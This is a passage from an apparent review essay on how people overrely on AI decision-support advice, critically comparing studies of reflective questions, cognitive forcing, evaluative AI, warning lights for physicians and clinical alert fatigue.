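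Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between them was significant (p = 0.008), with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19, which here means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, nor did the group that answered both sets of questions. Underreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the control group, but none of the differences between groups was significant.

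Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their test of overreliance shows only that these questions worked better than the what-if questions. The questions about assumptions may have helped, the what-if questions may have done harm, or both. The test also overstates how certain the difference is, because the effect size they report is only possible if they treated all 285 answers as independent, when the answers came from 95 people who each reviewed three faulty plans. Someone who is careless with one plan will probably be careless with the next, so these answers contain less information than answers from 285 people would.

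### Two analyses that seem to disagree

A second analysis in the same paper appears to show the opposite. The first analysis compares the groups' raw results. The second uses a statistical model to predict whether each answer was accurate, adjusting for the task, the participant's thinking style and their experience with AI. Both cover all five tasks and give credit for recognising a sound plan as well as for finding an error, so they measure overall accuracy, not just overreliance.

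| Group | Rank in raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model, as printed | Accuracy if the model predicts errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

In the model as printed, the assumptions group is the least accurate of the four. Statistical adjustment can change the order of groups, but it is very unlikely to reverse it exactly. The task results are also reversed, with participants less accurate on the plans with errors in the raw results but more accurate on them in the model.

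The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts wrong answers instead of right ones. They interpret the assumptions group's low figure as meaning that its members were less likely to make an incorrect judgement, which makes sense only if 33% is an error rate. The last column of the table shows the results if the coding was reversed, and they agree with the raw ranking.

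If this is right, the model provides the best evidence so far for reflective questions. The odds of a wrong judgement in the assumptions group would be 0.45 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). But the paper also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison after correcting for comparisons between several groups. Such a correction would raise 0.002 to about 0.01, not 0.33. The smaller gap between the assumptions group and the group with both sets of questions has a corrected p-value of 0.06, which is also hard to understand, since a smaller gap between groups of similar size should have a higher p-value. Some of these figures must be wrong. Questions about assumptions seem promising, but the result needs to be corrected or replicated before anyone builds on it.

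The two kinds of question also differed in form as well as subject. A language model had written a separate assumptions question, with suggested answers, for every step, whereas the what-if questions were the same for every plan. Participants in the assumptions group looked at several steps on average, although they had to look at only one. In the app task, anyone who opened the question about the fifth step had to consider why a report on customer reviews should emphasise praise. A participant in the what-if group might reasonably have chosen "Read and categorize user reviews" as the most critical step, explained that the report would fail without it, and never thought about the fifth step.

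The suggested answers may have helped too. For a plan to write a library notice, one suggested answer was that "dramatic and overly promotional language" is more engaging. An answer like this alerts the reader to what might be wrong with a step, much as a question about bruises prompts a doctor to consider abuse. So the questions about assumptions may have worked better than those about consequences only because they were more specific.

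Neither kind of question was well suited to the plan with a missing step, since participants could only select steps already in the plan. Questions based on a DSS's own data have the same limitation. A question about what the plan leaves out might have worked better, but no group received one.

In a separate study, the researchers interviewed 12 people while they used the different versions. One participant had skimmed the draft about the app and didn't know how to begin checking it. The question about assumptions led them back to one step of the plan, which they noticed seemed to rely on information the user had not provided. This shows that reflective questions sometimes work as intended. Participants often returned to the source material while answering either kind of question, even if they had barely looked at it before.

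Dropouts may also have affected the result of the main experiment. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least patient people left the assumptions group, those who remained would have been more careful reviewers even without the questions. But 59 people finished in the group with both sets of questions, so the extra work can't be the whole reason for the dropouts.

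### A chatbot that won't give the answer

A much larger trial tested a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving advice. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of short decisions designed to reveal common biases. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares people who had no chatbot with three other groups. The first group could consult a chatbot, and the second had to send it at least one message before answering. The third also had to send a message, but their chatbot had instructions to ask questions and not give answers. Its sample questions included "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and "What would a successful outcome look like?"

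In one task, participants imagined that they were taxi drivers. Drivers were late 11% of the time on one route to the airport and 15% of the time on the other. Participants had taken the 11% route, and half of them learned that their passenger had missed the flight. Many people switched to the worse route, although a single late journey is a poor reason to do so. The other tasks tested whether people stuck with a hotel room because they had already paid for it, whether a random number influenced their estimate of daily births in the US, and whether an unattractive third option changed their choice of magazine subscription.

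The table shows the size of each bias. The figures for the reflective chatbot are calculated from BIT's regression results.

| Bias | No chatbot | Required chatbot, direct advice | Required chatbot, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent (percentage points) | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Judging by the outcome (percentage points) | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Random number (shift in median estimate) | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
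| Unattractive third option (percentage points) | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, while direct advice significantly reduced three. The difference is unsurprising in the taxi task, where direct advice could point out that 11% is less than 15%, while a general question about assumptions leaves people to find that for themselves. A more specific question, such as "Does one late journey change how often each route is late?", might have worked better.

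Direct advice backfired in the magazine task. The chatbot sometimes identified the third option as a way to make the expensive subscription look attractive, but recommended that subscription anyway. People given this muddled advice were more susceptible to the bias than those without a chatbot. The reflective chatbot's users were less affected, and their difference from the group without a chatbot was not significant at the usual level. This fits the idea that a system can't mislead people with advice it doesn't give. But those users also missed the good advice in the other three tasks.

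The questions did have one clear effect, on how participants judged two moral dilemmas. In one, a person could save five people by diverting a train towards one person, and in the other, by pushing someone in front of it. Most people approve of diverting the train but not of pushing someone. The gap in approval was about 14 percentage points smaller with the reflective chatbot, perhaps because the questions made people notice what the cases have in common. BIT describes this as more consistent decision-making, but there are respectable moral reasons to treat the cases differently, so greater consistency isn't necessarily an improvement.

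A large caveat to these results is that only 65% of the reflective group finished, compared with 94% of those without a chatbot. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, accounting for this dropout could substantially shrink or even reverse some of the effects. When participants later faced two similar decisions without a chatbot, the groups did not differ significantly, so, as in the study of residents who had learned deliberate reflection, there was no sign that the questions had created a habit.

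BIT's trial did not measure overreliance on recommendations, because the reflective chatbot didn't make any. No group received both advice and questions, as users of a reflection machine would.

### Questions in tutoring and writing tools

Questions have looked more successful in studies of learning. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three designs that make people do more of the thinking. Each of the 85 participants, mostly students, used one of the four chatbots to understand an academic concept and solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. The first design gave an explanation, then asked users to "Explain what you understood from my response". The second presented counterarguments and questions that contrasted the answer with a plausible mistake. The third guided users through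 the problem with hints but held back the solution.

A researcher graded how well participants understood each task. On the puzzle, users of the standard chatbot scored an average of 1.40 out of 4. Those who received guided hints scored significantly higher (a large effect, d = 1.14, p = 0.002). Users of the other two designs also scored higher, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No design was significantly better than the standard chatbot at teaching the concept.

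The three designs also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and offered summaries and quizzes, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. Hints, unlike purely reflective questions, also supply part of the answer. The experiment didn't test whether students became better at rejecting wrong advice, which doesn't necessarily follow from understanding a puzzle better.

The second design presented about 2.5 optional quizzes per task, of which participants answered only about 0.8. If doctors can skip a question, its quality may matter less than whether they read it.

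Two other studies from 2025 tried designs that resemble reflective questions. Drosos and colleagues studied provocations, short critiques that point out possible problems with an AI's suggestion or alternatives to it. According to Eleftheriou and colleagues, provocations led people to pause and think critically before accepting suggestions. Reicherts and colleagues studied an assistant that builds on the user's own reasoning. Both designs could plausibly reduce overreliance. However, a provocation tells people what might be wrong and the assistant adds reasons of its own, while a reflective question leaves people to come up with the reasons themselves.

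*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's writing resembled an AI's suggestions. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for errors beforehand, so borrowing from them was not a mistake. They then built an interface that shows writers how much they have borrowed, but tried it with only four people. The results concern influence on writing, not overreliance in the sense used here, so they provide little evidence about whether people accept wrong advice.

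### Is there a pattern?

The table compares the experiments that put questions to people.

| Study | What the questions were about | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Whether a conclusion follows | No help, or explanations | Judgement of logic, with a system that was always right | Better at recognising flawed statements |
| Chen and colleagues | How foods affect blood sugar | The same people's earlier answers | Accuracy, with advice that was wrong in 22.5% of cases | No significant gain |
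| Ghosh and colleagues | The assumptions behind a plan, or what happens if a step fails | No questions | Overreliance on three faulty plans | Assumptions better than what-if, neither significantly different from no questions |
| BIT | General prompts to reflect | No chatbot, or direct advice | Four biases | No significant reduction |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | The user's own explanation, counterarguments or the next step | Standard chatbot | Graded understanding | Guided hints better on one of two tasks |

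The tasks and measures differ too much to average the results. The most plausible pattern is that questions help when they direct people to a particular piece of reasoning. The questions with the best results asked whether a certain conclusion followed, what a certain step assumed, or what the next step in a puzzle should be. The general prompts in BIT's trial and the what-if template did little. In the medical experiments, an invitation to reconsider also changed few diagnoses, while specific tasks and information often helped.

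The meal experiment fits this pattern less well. Its questions were about the particular foods on the plate, yet they brought no significant gain. They may have failed because they were about nutrition in general rather than the system's reason for choosing a meal, or because the groups were too small to show a benefit. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, so the pattern is best treated as a hypothesis. Testing it would take an experiment that varies how specific the questions are but not their subject.

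Such an experiment would also need both sound and flawed advice, and a group that makes the same decisions without questions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) has a suitable design, although it tests written justifications rather than questions. Students accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions about their writing. Some suggestions were sound, such as adding relevant details about how they had collected their data, and others were flawed, such as drawing an illogical conclusion from the results. There were two main groups of 65 students each, and only one had to justify every decision in writing. Comparing the groups can show whether students who write justifications reject more of the flawed suggestions or more suggestions of every kind.

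No experiment appears to have tested Fischer and colleagues' ten types of question against overreliance yet. Ghosh and colleagues cite the taxonomy but took their questions from a different theory of critical thinking. Their most successful question doesn't fit neatly into any of the ten types, because it is about what the AI has assumed, while the taxonomy's question about assumptions is about what the decision-maker has taken for granted. Danry and colleagues tested questions close to the type about causal structure, but with a system that made no mistakes. Designers therefore have no direct evidence about which of the ten types would best help a doctor or loan officer reject wrong advice.

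## Do other ways of making people think work as well?

A question on a screen delays the decision and prompts people to come up with an answer themselves. It often also adds information and hints that the advice may be wrong. Comparing questions with no questions can't show which of these effects matters, but some other interventions have only one or two of them, so testing those can help. If a simple delay works as well as a good question, for example, designers don't need to write one.

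### Holding the advice back

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and with what. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

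Two ordinary designs displayed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs held both back:

- On demand: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

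The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrates.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The fall in overreliance from 64% to 48% was significant (p = 0.003). No experiment has shown as much for reflective questions. But people in the forcing designs regained less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice, and their accuracy across all meals barely changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so by a rough calculation from rounded averages, accuracy with right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. People therefore seem to have lost most of their gain because they made less use of good advice. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement,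 overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

None of the forcing designs included a question about the meal. Ghosh and colleagues say people in the experiment had to consider why the AI might be wrong, but no design required that. The results therefore support using delay and independent thought, not reflective questions.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, which at face value means that waiting half a minute helped as much as having to commit to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues expected waiting to work because people would form their own hypothesis and then check the AI's explanation against it. However, the researchers divided about 200 people among nine designs, three of them exploratory, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The on-demand design may also have worked simply because people who never clicked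 the button never saw any bad advice.

Having people decide first can also make them reject good advice, as it did in the face-matching experiments. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists made less use of an AI's advice after deciding alone, although the AI was more accurate.

### Did people dislike being forced to think?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were small and not significant. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.72 for the forcing designs and 3.91 for the ordinary ones, and willingness averaged 3.62 and 3.78. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

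The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. Participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. The designs that made people think may have been unpleasant, but people who never noticed the system's mistakes also had less reason to dislike it.

The researchers also compared people with high and low need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source of carbohydrates by almost the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The share who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, but only the high group's gain was significant.

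The larger benefit for people who enjoy thinking appears mostly in the harder version of the task, where nearly everyone failed. Also, a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ. The finding is plausible, but other researchers often cite it with more confidence than these numbers justify.

### Leaving part of the reasoning to the person

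*Beyond Recommendations*, a 2024 paper on AI support for pilots, objects to cognitive forcing because withholding advice leaves people without help while they think. A possible compromise is a partial explanation, in which the system gives some of the reasoning and the person works out the rest. In the loan example, the system might tell the officer that the caterer's income fell by 40% but not what this means for repayment.

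De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this approach in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). According to De Jong's summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), need for cognition again affected how people responded, as did the difficulty of the task. People engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

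This behaviour is partly sensible, because someone who can't judge a case may do best to follow a system that is usually right. But it means that forcing helps least when people most need help to spot an error. The behaviour also relies on people knowing their own abilities, and an overconfident officer may reason independently and reject good advice.

People may also weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They found that explanations can reduce overreliance without forcing people to think, and argue that people will use an explanation if it is easy enough to check.

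If they are right, specific questions may work better than general ones because they make checking easier. The officer can answer "Does last year's income reflect what the applicant earns now?" with one phone call, but would have to search the whole case to answer "What are you taking for granted?" The questions about assumptions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment also directed people to one step of a plan. Perhaps highlighting that step alone would have worked just as well.

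### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that a system with cognitive forcing still gives reasons only for its own recommendation. Miller compares it to a friend named Bluster who pauses before stating an opinion. Miller's alternative is evaluative AI, in which the system doesn't need to recommend anything. It narrows the options to the plausible ones, the person chooses which one to examine, and the system presents the evidence for and against it.

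In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the system highlights three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine the other two options the same way.

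Evidence against an option seems especially valuable. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation helps little with this because it justifies the recommendation.

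Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 online participants, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. Their system measured the evidence from each feature, such as a house's age, with this formula:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the option is true ÷ probability of the feature if it is false)

A weight is positive when the evidence supports the option and negative when the evidence counts against it. Suppose half of high-priced houses are new, compared with a quarter of other houses. Being new then has a weight of log (0.5 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.69, so it supports a high price. Being old has a weight of log (0.5 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.41.

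One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence about all three price levels, also without the prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
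| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures how well people's stated confidence matches whether they are right. The third group had significantly better scores than the other two and took no longer.

When the model was wrong, hiding its prediction reduced agreement with it by about 20 percentage points, whichever evidence people saw. Evidence about the other options did not reduce agreement further, but it helped people reach the right answer when the model was right. So hiding the prediction seems to have reduced overreliance, while the extra evidence prevented most of the underreliance that would otherwise have followed.

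This is hard to call a fall in overreliance, because only the first group saw a prediction they could accept or reject. The others could agree with a wrong model by chance, or because the same features misled them both. The balance of gains and losses also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were wrong in only one case in ten and people behaved the same way, replacing the recommendation with evidence for every option would prevent about two agreements with wrong predictions per hundred cases, but cause about six more disagreements with right ones.

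Evidence can mislead people as well. When Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers, everyone chose a medium price for one expensive house because the evidence supported that price. The system calculates its evidence from the same data as its prediction, so an error in one will often appear in the other. The loan officer would have the same problem, since the caterer's out-of-date income would appear as evidence against approval.

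### Other tests of pro and con evidence

Kornowicz (2024) came to a less favourable conclusion in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated how likely each person was to earn more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. In the evaluative AI group, participants could click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. The other groups received no help, only a recommendation, only the evidence, or both the recommendation and the evidence.

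Evaluative AI did not significantly improve the estimates, and participants made little use of the evidence. Le and colleagues may have found a different result because they showed some evidence by default instead of putting it behind buttons. Kornowicz gave people the control that Miller recommends, and many apparently used it to avoid the extra work. Miller had acknowledged the risk that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence. Each person made only four estimates, though, so the experiment can't show much about how people respond when a system is wrong.

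*Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) describes a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues of explanations for and against a decision. The physicians liked how these made them reflect, but their accuracy did not rise.

Showing people several options can also backfire. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with help from a language model in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses carried a higher risk that they would follow wrong advice. The list lacked the evidence for and against each option that evaluative AI provides, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more options make people more critical. It also fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, because a doctor can check individual steps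 more easily than a bare list.

A newer proposal would make evaluative AI more like a recommender again. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes a system that weighs the arguments for and against each hypothesis and then ranks them. The ranking is supposed to express the system's preferences without settling the decision, but a busy doctor may treat the top-ranked hypothesis as a recommendation. Miller had already warned that people could fixate on the most likely option if the system displayed probabilities.

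### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against an opinion to test it, whether or not the opinion is right. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues had language models play this role while groups of people made decisions with AI advice. Some models argued against the AI's recommendation, and others against the group's majority opinion. The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against the AI's recommendation.

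A devil's advocate raises doubt and gives reasons for it, but people can read the objection without having to come up with anything themselves. The doubt alone can't help them tell right advice from wrong, because the devil's advocate objects to both. Any improvement in appropriate reliance must come from the reasons, which should be stronger when the advice is wrong. A capable language model may reduce this difference by arguing persuasively against a correct diagnosis. A doctor working alone also can't discuss the objection with a group to find its flaws.

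### A warning light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a signal to show doctors which advice to be suspicious of. The trial used much the same procedure as the earlier Pakistani trial, but all 72 physicians could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The advice came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1.

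The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group saw two cues as well. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. ClinicalTrialsFinder gives the rules for the colours:

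- Red: the rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: the rating is at or above the usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: the rating is 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT were right 85% of the time, a rating of 70% would turn the light red and a rating of 90% would turn it orange.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That is about half the gap in scores between flawed and unaltered advice in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

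The result suggests that people can make better use of advice without being asked a question. Many people, like the medical students who attended the seminar on cognitive biases, may be willing to think but not know when it is worthwhile, and a red light shows a doctor which case to spend time on.

Besides prompting thought, however, the light gives physicians the combined opinion of three other models. After a red light, they may have reasoned more carefully, or they may have trusted the second opinion over the first and so moved their reliance from one system to another. The score also measures the quality of reasoning, not how many errors the physicians accepted, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

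The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations deliberately, which probably helped too. Other models have a good chance of detecting a serious mistake that someone has inserted. They are less likely to detect one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they may have learned from similar material and make the same errors. All three might then approve the wrong diagnosis, and the green light would encourage the doctor to accept it. The trial is good evidence that an accurate warning helps, but a hospital would need to know how often the warning is accurate for errors that occur naturally.

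Showing the AI's uncertainty doesn't always help. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence when it was low, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Kornowicz describes a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw the explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct. They thought more independently and overrelied less. Withholding doubtful advice may therefore work better than showing it with a confidence percentage.

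### What this means for questions

These results suggest that the timing of a question may matter as much as its wording. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs let people think before they saw the advice, while people using a reflection machine typically get the question after they have seen the recommendation. Asking the loan officer about the caterer's income before revealing the system's estimate would combine the two approaches. The officer might then use good advice less, but a specific question should limit this by giving them something to check.

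Designers could also use a warning signal to decide when to ask a reflective question. A red light marks a recommendation as doubtful but doesn't show the doctor what is wrong with it. A question could direct the doctor to the relevant symptom or test. Asking only in doubtful cases would avoid many pointless interruptions and cast less doubt on good advice than asking every time.

Questions still have an advantage because they can send people to look for information outside the system, which the alternatives mostly don't do. Three other models given the caterer's file would use the same out-of-date income and would probably also recommend refusing the loan, so the light would be green. A list of evidence for and against approval would contain the same mistake, and a 30-second delay would help only if the officer thought of calling the caterer.

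Researchers do not know whether this advantage matters in practice, because the most useful comparisons are missing. No experiment appears to have compared a reflective question with an equally long delay, which would show whether the question's content matters. Danry and colleagues compared questions with statements of the same information, but their system never gave wrong advice. No one seems to have compared a question about a doubtful step with a highlight on that step, or a warning light alone with a light and a question.

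## Whom do the questions help, and what do they cost?

Fischer and colleagues showed their back-pain prototype to six spine clinicians who already knew the decision-support system it copies. The clinicians mostly thought the questions wouldn't help them reflect on their own decisions. Some questions were about things they always consider, such as earlier operations, and others were about things they thought minor, such as the patient's age.

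They did see other uses. A question could remind a clinician who is tired at the end of the day to check something, start a conversation with the patient, or draw attention to a treatment other than the one with the best prediction. It could also show novices how the system works, so that they don't simply accept its output. For example, they might learn that it can give too much weight to an operation from 20 years ago.

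From the interviews, the researchers drew five features of an effective question:

- It fits the context.
- It addresses something that isn't part of the clinician's standard reasoning.
- The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It isn't too demanding.

These features can conflict. A reminder is useful because it concerns something the clinician normally considers but has forgotten. The best questions for the caterer and the man with stenosis were fairly demanding.

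Six interviews can reveal reactions and reasons that designers hadn't thought of, and the complaint that age matters little is specific enough to act on. But the interviews can't show how common these views are or whether the questions change decisions. Clinicians also can't report mistakes they don't notice. For example, a clinician who forgets to ask one patient in fifty about an earlier operation will sincerely say that they always ask.

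Users' preferences can also be a poor guide to which questions work. In *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine* (Venhuizen, 2022), five Dutch police officers and nine students watched video clips of pedestrians and decided whom to search for weapons. After most decisions, a mock reflection machine displayed a question or a notice. Both groups rated a version of "Are you sure?" most relevant, although the medical experiments suggest such general questions do little.

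The officers changed at most four of their 100 decisions. One officer decided to search a pedestrian after reading a notice, invented for the study, that 95% of weapon carriers in the area had luggage. According to another invented notice, 90% of all passers-by had luggage, so it gave little reason for suspicion.

### Time and mental effort

*ReflectEd* (Sakib, Tarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people spend on reflection and how often they skip it. Twenty students designed posters in pairs over a week, and an AI system prompted them to reflect on their progress. Half had a regular programme with prompts on three days. The other half had a deeper programme, which also let them see a partner's reflection and added a fourth day of planning.

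Students completed 97% of the reflections in the regular programme and 80% in the deeper one. They spent an average of 180 seconds on each regular reflection and 228 seconds on each deeper one. The deeper group felt slightly better prepared for their final meeting (4.15 versus 3.84 out of 5). With ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the lower completion rate in the deeper programme fits the plausible idea that people skip prompts that take more effort.

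The students had a week and no patients waiting. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day would need an hour and a half to reflect on each for three minutes. At the 17 seconds per case that the Canadian residents spent on their second look, it would take less than ten minutes, but that second look changed few diagnoses. The amount of reflection that a busy doctor has time for in every case may be too little to help.

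Questions can also reduce mental effort. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes a two-week study of 29 actors who kept journals in the voice of their characters. A tool asked them three questions a day but would not write for them, and they found journaling less of a burden with the questions than without. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), a programmer whose assistant asked design questions said they would have missed at least five decisions without the questions.

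The actors and programmers had to do the work anyway, and the questions gave them somewhere to start. A doctor with a DSS already has a recommendation and can accept it with a click, so a question will usually feel like extra work.

### Irritation and habituation

Even people who benefit from questions find some of them annoying. Four of the programmers thought some questions were irrelevant, and one called them "too detailed" at one point and "too obvious" at another. People also react differently to being slowed down. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers whose AI tool deliberately produced unfinished ideas. Some found this "liberating", while others felt only that it held them back.

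A police officer in training told Venhuizen that a reflection machine would probably be superfluous, because officers already learn to reflect, and that it sounded like a machine for criticising people. Venhuizen was still calling it a "falsification machine" at the time, which probably contributed to that impression. The five officers who tried the later version did not feel criticised, and most either wanted more questions or were neutral about the number. One initially wanted as few as possible, because police training had taught them not to stray far from their first thought. These reactions came from a single session, and officers may tire of the questions with repeated use.

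De Jong expects people to learn to answer repeated prompts without thinking, as they learn to dismiss computer warnings. No study seems to have followed the same professionals through months of reflective questions, so the best evidence comes from alerts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The software checked the clinician's notes and decisions in the background. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician could ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

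In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues for whom the software ran without showing alerts. Penda judged the red alerts to be generally good, so clinicians were dismissing sound advice before they had much time to get used to the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues', and they began to correct more of the problems. Over the whole study, clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

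The study shows that an organisation can get busy clinicians to respond to interruptions. But an alert identifies a problem and suggests a fix, and Penda could count how often clinicians fixed the problem. A manager can't easily count how often a doctor has seriously considered a question, and a target for answered questions would encourage quick, empty answers.

### Asking only when it matters

Asking fewer questions would reduce all these drawbacks. Penda found that clinicians began to ignore alerts if the software raised too many, so it relaxed the rules for alerts about gaps in a patient's history. A reflection machine could similarly ask a question only when the person has decided unusually fast or the advice is doubtful.

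A question triggered when someone accepts advice quickly would interrupt experts who recognise a case at once and miss people who accept wrong advice slowly. Such a trigger is aimed at what *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls weak automation bias, in which someone doesn't look at the available evidence against the advice. The paper calls it strong automation bias when someone sees that evidence and follows the advice anyway.

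An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has been cited as an example of strong automation bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. These experts had already formed their own views, so measuring their speed might not have revealed which of them needed a question.

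If officers are asked questions only when the system's advice is doubtful, the questions will miss errors in advice that looks clear, and bad data can make wrong advice look clear. The system estimated the caterer's risk of default at 12%, close to the 10% limit, so a rule to ask about borderline cases would have caught the mistake. But if the same out-of-date income had pushed the estimate to 25%, the officer would have received no question.

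A doctor who is used to seeing questions only in doubtful cases may also take the lack of one as a sign that the advice is safe. Research on pilots distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no prompt appeared. Before Penda's software had a green tick, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was on its way. Designers could reduce the risk of false reassurance by also asking questions in a random sample of other cases, which would show them what their trigger was missing.

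The software could also respond to what the person has already done. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compares a system that gives people access to generative AI once they have visibly engaged with their task to one that makes them wait about as long whatever they do. In lending, the software could skip the question about income if the officer had already opened the caterer's recent accounts. Opening a file doesn't prove that someone has read it, but it is probably better evidence of attention than speed.

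The question must also come while the plan is still easy to change. Penda first considered checking decisions when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version ran its check whenever the clinician finished a section of the record.

### When speed pays

De Jong points out that organisations often buy AI to make decisions faster, while reflective prompts slow them down. If a clinic is paid per visit and each visit takes ten minutes, spending an hour and a half a day on reflection costs it the fees from nine visits. A rival product without questions will look more efficient, especially if nobody measures the errors that the questions prevent.

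There is little direct evidence on how well reflective questions work under time pressure, but the pathology experiment suggests that hurried people need help. Time pressure did not make the experts switch to wrong advice more often, but when they did switch, their estimates suffered more. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke) accepts that a high degree of automation may be best when little is at stake or time is very short. That is sensible in an emergency, but a clinic that schedules ten-minute visits could schedule longer ones instead.

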